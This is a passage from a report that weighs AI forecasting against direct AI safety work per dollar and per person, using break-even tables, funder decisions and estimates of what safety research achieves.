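AI agents can do a growing share of the work that junior researchers used to do. The organisations that MATS interviewed found that senior engineers got much more out of these agents because they noticed when the code was badly designed, while junior engineers often accepted it and produced programs that someone had to rewrite. The organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, and more people with research taste, meaning the ability to choose promising questions and plan projects well. AI has advanced quickly in the year since those interviews, so the change may come sooner.

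This means that safety research loses more when an experienced researcher spends time on forecasting. If a researcher used to direct three assistants and now directs 30 AI agents, a month away leaves ten times as much work without good direction. But AI systems now answer short-term forecasting questions about as well as skilled humans, so most people who do this for a living could leave forecasting without making the answers much worse. Whether they would add much to safety research depends on whether they have skills that the agents lack.

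Some forecasting is still a sensible part of a researcher's training. The organisations in the MATS interviews wanted researchers to learn about forecasting and the economics of computing power so they could judge which threats are plausible and which research would address them. A few weeks of this training might keep a researcher from spending years on the wrong problem.

Research taste is also what Lifland most wants forecasters to study. He told AXRP that if AI progress suddenly accelerates, it will probably be because AI has become good at choosing research, and that essentially nobody has publicly measured how quickly this ability is improving. He suggested testing how well AI systems predict the results of experiments. Designing such tests would take time from people with good research taste, whom safety organisations already struggle to find. But the results would help those organisations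 plan. If AI will have good research taste within a year or two, there is little point in spending three to five years teaching it to new researchers, but if AI improves slowly, the field should free up more senior people to teach.

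## How do the two compare per dollar and per person?

Forecasting uses money and people that could have gone to direct work, so it has to improve the remaining direct work enough to make up for the loss. A break-even test shows how large that improvement must be. The test is original to this report and counts only the benefits that come from making direct work more effective.

### The break-even test

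Suppose a share f of all resources goes to forecasting and the rest goes to direct work. If output is proportional to resources, direct work falls from 1 to 1 − f, and forecasting breaks even when:

Improvement in the remaining work = f / (1 − f)

At f = 5%, the remaining 95% has to become 5.3% more effective (0.05/0.95). If output instead grows with the square root of resources, giving up 5% of them reduces output by only 2.5%, and a 2.6% improvement is enough.

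| Share spent on forecasting | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement needed, proportional output | 1.0% | 2.0% | 5.3% | 11.1% | 25% |
| Improvement needed, square-root output | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 5.4% | 11.8% |

AI forecasting probably received about $10 million in 2025, or about 2% of AI safety funding. Even if it received $25 million, its share was 4.4%, and making the rest of AI safety work 4.6% more effective would have been enough to justify the spending.

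Cook's spending model gives some idea of whether that is plausible. Knowing which of two timelines was right could raise the chance of success by at most about 10% for a funder, or about 6% for a community managing its skills and people. If output is proportional to resources, perfect knowledge would justify spending up to 9.1% of resources on timelines for the funder and 5.7% for the community. A field that spends 2% needs only a fifth of the funder's gain, or a third of the community's, to break even. The square-root row probably suits the funder better, because having 10% more money increased the chance of success by only about 5% in one run of a closely related model. In that case, a tenth of the possible gain would be enough.

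These thresholds are low, but timeline research has to meet them with imperfect forecasts that funders may ignore. The test also compares today's forecasting with none. If donors stopped funding forecasting, they would still have what they learned from earlier forecasts, so they would lose only part of the improvement.

### Why the next dollar can fail the test

Forecasting can pass the test overall even if the last dollar spent on it reduces total output. Suppose the first 1% of resources spent on forecasting makes direct work 5% more effective, and each further 1% adds half as much as the one before. The table shows total output, where 100 is the output without forecasting.

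| Share spent on forecasting | 0% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in direct work | 0% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| Total output | 100 | 104.0 | 105.4 | 105.5 | 105.0 | 104.2 |

When forecasting takes 5% of resources, it improves direct work by 9.7%, well above the 5.3% needed to pass the test. Yet the field would produce more if it cut forecasting to 3%. In this example, forecasting would still just pass the test at 9% of all resources, three times the best share.

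A donor therefore needs to apply the test to one grant at a time. AI safety funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, so a $1 million forecasting grant would break even if it improved the use of that money by about 0.05%. It could do this by leading a funder to move $1 million from a project that would have achieved nothing to one of average value, or to move $10 million to projects that were better by a tenth of the average value.

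The test for one person is similar. The field had about 1,100 people in the 2025 headcount. If one of them forecasts full-time, making up for the lost direct work requires each of the others to gain the equivalent of a little under two hours of work a year, or ten people to become 10% more productive. If the forecaster would have been five times as useful as the average colleague in direct work, the total gain has to be five times as large.

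This calculation makes anything that could help a whole field at once look good. A good literature review, a better conference or shared software might pass the same test, so a donor who finds the numbers persuasive still has to ask whether forecasting is the best way to get that benefit.

### Which comparison is fair?

In the debate on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Abramovitch compared forecasting with hens that no longer live in cages, about 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation, and AI bills that have passed or almost passed. He argued that donors who fund risky projects in the hope of large benefits also have to stop funding the ones that don't work. The Founders Pledge commenter replied that forecasting has had too little time for anyone to know whether it works.

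Rosenberg thinks the closest comparisons are organisations that measure things for everyone's benefit, such as Our World in Data and Epoch AI, and think tanks such as GovAI, which studies AI governance. Their work helps many readers a little at a time, so evaluators find the benefits hard to trace. He points out that governments and donors are spending many billions of dollars on AI policy. If forecasts change people's views on that policy, he thinks it is reasonable to spend a very small fraction of the money on understanding the situation better.

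Another commenter objected to Abramovitch's examples because most forecasting money comes from donors who want to reduce long-term risks and would not otherwise have spent it on hens or malaria. The commenter estimated that less than $2 million a year of animal welfare money goes to forecasting. By this argument, forecasting should be compared with AI safety grants rather than malaria nets. If people defend forecasting mainly by its use for AI, it has to do as much good as the best AI safety grant the same donor could make.

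Rosenberg's comparison helps us decide how to evaluate forecasting, since nobody should expect a measurement project to produce a count of lives saved. But forecasting still has to meet the same standard as other uses of the money, because a donor can spend each dollar only once. His argument about a small fraction supports having some forecasting, but not necessarily more than there is now.

The demand for tangible results is a problem for AI safety research too. One person who replied to Abramovitch pointed out that his list of successes contained no advances in technical AI safety. A donor who funded only work with visible results might have to drop much of that research along with the forecasting tournaments.

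The Founders Pledge commenter found Abramovitch most convincing on pay, reasoning that good forecasters would earn much more if precise forecasts were really so useful at the moment. That argument is reasonable for forecasts that help a single buyer, such as a hedge fund. It is weaker for a published forecast of AI risk, because thousands of people can use it without paying and no single reader has much reason to cover the cost.

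### Four things the money can buy

People who know forecasting well rate some kinds of spending much more highly than others.

| Spending | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate methods | A researcher at the Social Science Prediction Platform still finds large improvements | The Founders Pledge commenter doubts that institutions can use extra precision |
| Platforms and tournaments | The Swift Centre's representative would pay hundreds of thousands of dollars to maintain core platforms | A Swift Centre forecaster thinks Metaculus has taken a lot of money without clearly changing much |
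| Forecasting inside institutions | The Founders Pledge commenter considers this the best case for funding | Most evidence that it works is private |
| Answers to chosen questions | One commenter would learn more if somebody paid for more forecasts on important questions | The same commenter would not pay for this personally |

The researcher's results complicate the case against paying for accuracy. Averaging several people's forecasts of research findings cut the squared error by about 60%. Small adjustments to that average cut the remaining error by about 60%, leaving about 16% of the original. These gains are much larger than the difference between 63% and 65%. But the platform's forecasters tend to be experts, so the same adjustments may help less with questions about AI.

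The strongest agreement is about platforms. The Swift Centre's representative thinks most forecasting money went to the wrong things, platforms and research, and expects commercial markets to meet much of the need for public forecasts. Hundreds of thousands of dollars is far less than the $11.25 million that Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus for its platform. The Swift Centre earns most of its money by helping organisations use forecasts in decisions, so it would benefit if donors moved their money to that work.

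Its forecaster would have preferred more small and unusual projects, such as new rules for how groups combine their judgments. The hope is that one would prove comparable to the joint-stock company, which changed how strangers could own a business together. A donor who finds this plausible would have to accept that nearly all such projects will fail. The table offers little support for funding another general-purpose tournament, and somewhat more for funding forecasts for a named institution that has agreed in advance to use them.

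### What funders have done

According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving has long tried to equalise marginal returns, so that an extra dollar does about as much good in any of its funds. If one area offers higher returns, money should move there until the difference disappears. There is little evidence that Coefficient Giving decided to close the Forecasting Fund because it expected higher returns elsewhere, although the decision looks like that kind of judgement.

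On 25 February, Coefficient Giving updated its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning to say that it was winding down the fund and expected to support fewer projects than it had announced. It had planned to award $8–10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. Coefficient Giving gave no reason then, or when the fund became inactive five weeks later. It has not opened a new forecasting fund, and its remaining forecasting grants come from funds such as Navigating Transformative AI.

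Low returns are one possible reason, and a shortage of staff is another. Muehlhauser reports that his AI team closed a different request for proposals to free up time for creating new organisations, although it would have liked to do both. Whatever the reason, forecasting projects now compete for the same money as alignment and governance projects. One commenter who broadly agreed with Abramovitch welcomed this, presuming that each fund would judge forecasting grants by the same criteria as its other grants.

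Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, writes that people with short timelines have predicted recent progress much better than he did. He expected AI to slow down each year, and it didn't. The organisation's leaders have therefore focused more on the possibility that transformative AI is near, and Claire Zabel is building a team to prepare projects for that case.

Three of the organisation's longest-serving AI strategists, Cotra, Davidson and Joe Carlsmith, left during 2025. Berger is glad that places such as METR and Forethought can do their kind of work, but says he increasingly needs researchers who can turn it into plans for grants. He says a good theoretical paper on using AI labour for safety is still a long way from a funding plan. This suggests that one very large user of forecasts would gain more from help applying them than from another estimate of a date.

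Other funders still pay for forecasting. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* includes the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank starting a programme that will apply forecasting to strategic risks, introduce the practice in NATO governments and use AI forecasts. This is probably the grant that the Founders Pledge commenter investigated. The entry doesn't give the amount.

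Founders Pledge also funds governance work. It gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and communications to defend the UK's position on AI safety. To compare the two grants, an evaluator would need to know what NATO governments would have decided without the forecasts and what British ministers would have done without the polling, and the two are equally hard to find out.

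EA Funds, which pools money from many donors, launched the Transformative AI Fund this year to replace its Long-Term Future Fund. Its main purpose is to fund technical safety and governance, and it treats forecasting as one of the areas that support them. The fund began with only about $1 million, so these priorities are better evidence of how its managers see forecasting than of how much money forecasting will get.

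### What does direct work achieve per dollar?

The returns on direct work are just as hard to measure as those on forecasting, though critics of forecasting usually assume that direct work is better value for money. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, commissioned by the charity evaluator SoGive, rules out randomised trials because nobody can rerun the world with and without a safety project. It estimates roughly how much it costs to cut existential risk, the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, by 0.01 percentage points. For technical AI safety research, the estimate runs from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion.

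The method divides the cost of the whole AI safety community by the total reduction in risk it may have achieved. Suppose 1,000 people have worked for five years at $100,000 a year, for a total of $500 million. If they cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, each 0.01-point reduction cost $10 million. If they cut it by only 0.05 points, each 0.01-point reduction cost $100 million. Researchers can count people and salaries reasonably well, but the reduction in risk is a guess. The estimate uses a range of 0.01% to 2%, though SoGive thought the reduction could be higher.

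The estimate also leaves out any harm the safety movement may have done. Its author notes that people from the rationalist community, which overlaps with AI safety, were involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If the movement brought dangerous AI closer, its overall effect could be negative. Critics make the same complaint about forecasting.

Estimates per person are even further apart. In *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, one researcher's work saves 830 years of life in the low case and 5 million in the median case, a difference of about 6,000 times. Three assumptions account for all of it:

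| Assumption | Low case | Median case | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life at stake | 83 billion | 500 billion | 6 times |
| Expected cut in the risk | 1% chance of cutting it by 1% | 50% chance of cutting it by 5% | 250 times |
| Number of researchers | 10,000 | 2,500 | 4 times |

The guess about how well research works matters far more than the other two, and donors most need to know it when choosing between grants.

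Both calculations give averages, but a donor wants to know what the next person would add. A comment on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* points out that if 1,000 people would have a 10% chance of preventing a disaster, 500 would probably have much more than a 5% chance. Suppose they would have a 7% chance. The second 500 would then add 3 percentage points, or 0.006 percentage points each, compared with an average of 0.01 for all 1,000. Using the average would overstate the value of the next recruit by two thirds.

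Economic models of the whole problem do not help with this choice either. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) summarises a paper by the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones, which concludes that the United States should spend 1–8% of its GDP each year on reducing existential risk from AI. One reader of the summary asked how much risk each dollar would remove, since the right amount to spend has to depend on that. Even if the percentages are right, they only support more spending on risk reduction as a whole and do not show how much of it should go to forecasting.

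Funders have the same difficulty describing their own results. Coefficient Giving credits its global health grants with saving more than 100,000 lives. For AI safety, it instead describes the researchers and organisations it has supported, such as MATS, which reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field. That figure is good evidence that the programme produces safety researchers, but it doesn't measure how much safer they have made AI. Governance work has a visible result when a law passes, but the law's effect on the risk is again a matter of judgment.

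Poor estimates of the value of direct work matter little for the break-even test if a forecast helps only by improving that work, because the forecast's value is then a percentage of the work's value. A 1% improvement is worth the same share of the budget whether removing 0.01 points of risk costs $2 million or $1 billion. The absolute figures matter when a forecast does something else, such as persuading a government to act, or when a donor is choosing between AI safety and malaria nets.

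### If people are scarcer than money

New money could change the comparison. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged $112 billion in shares, and KSL reports that the company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. That 5% would be worth about $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

How quickly the money will arrive is uncertain. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* notes that wealthy people have historically given away about 1 to 1.5% of their wealth a year, while a widely read forecast of AI philanthropy assumes about 10%. If we again assume that 15% of the founders' giving goes to AI risk, the pledges would provide about $170 million to $250 million a year for AI risk at the historical rates. At the 10% rate, they would provide about $1.7 billion a year, nearly doubling the field's expected funding for 2026.

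As total funding grows, a forecast that every funder can use has to improve spending by a smaller percentage to justify its cost. A forecasting budget of $10 million has to improve the use of $1.85 billion by 0.54%, but if funding doubled, 0.27% would be enough. This holds only if the extra money pays for extra work. When funders cannot find people to run projects, the money goes unspent, and a forecast can improve little besides the decision about how long to hold it.

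In that situation, moving money from forecasting to direct work gains little, but moving people may gain a lot. If an unfilled grantmaking job at Coefficient Giving delays $30 million of grants by a year, and the delay destroys a tenth of their value, the vacancy costs the field $3 million. A forecaster on $200,000 a year who could have done that job would have to produce $3 million of value, 15 times their salary, to do as much good by forecasting. One reader of Muehlhauser's post proposed recruiting strong forecasters as grantmakers.

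Scott Alexander doubted that the money has to wait, and named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. Muehlhauser answered that a group might spend more money usefully and still fall below the return his team requires at the margin. If Alexander is right, any of those five groups could make good use of the $10 million that one commenter estimated for AI forecasting, so forecasting has to do more good with it than they would.

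A donor who thinks the field is limited mainly by people should judge a forecasting project by the staff it needs as well as its price. Spending $1 million on AI-generated forecasts takes much less of the field's staff time than spending it on a timeline model built by senior safety researchers.

Timelines also affect whether grantmakers expand existing organisations or help to start new ones. Expansion is quick, while starting organisations takes much more staff time at first but lets the field use more money later. Muehlhauser's team put more effort into starting organisations as its timelines shortened, even though one might expect shorter timelines to favour expansion. It did so because nobody suitable had applied to fill gaps such as specialised auditing and technology for verifying agreements. Shorter timelines made the gaps more urgent, but the team also had to know which gaps existed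 and who could fill them.
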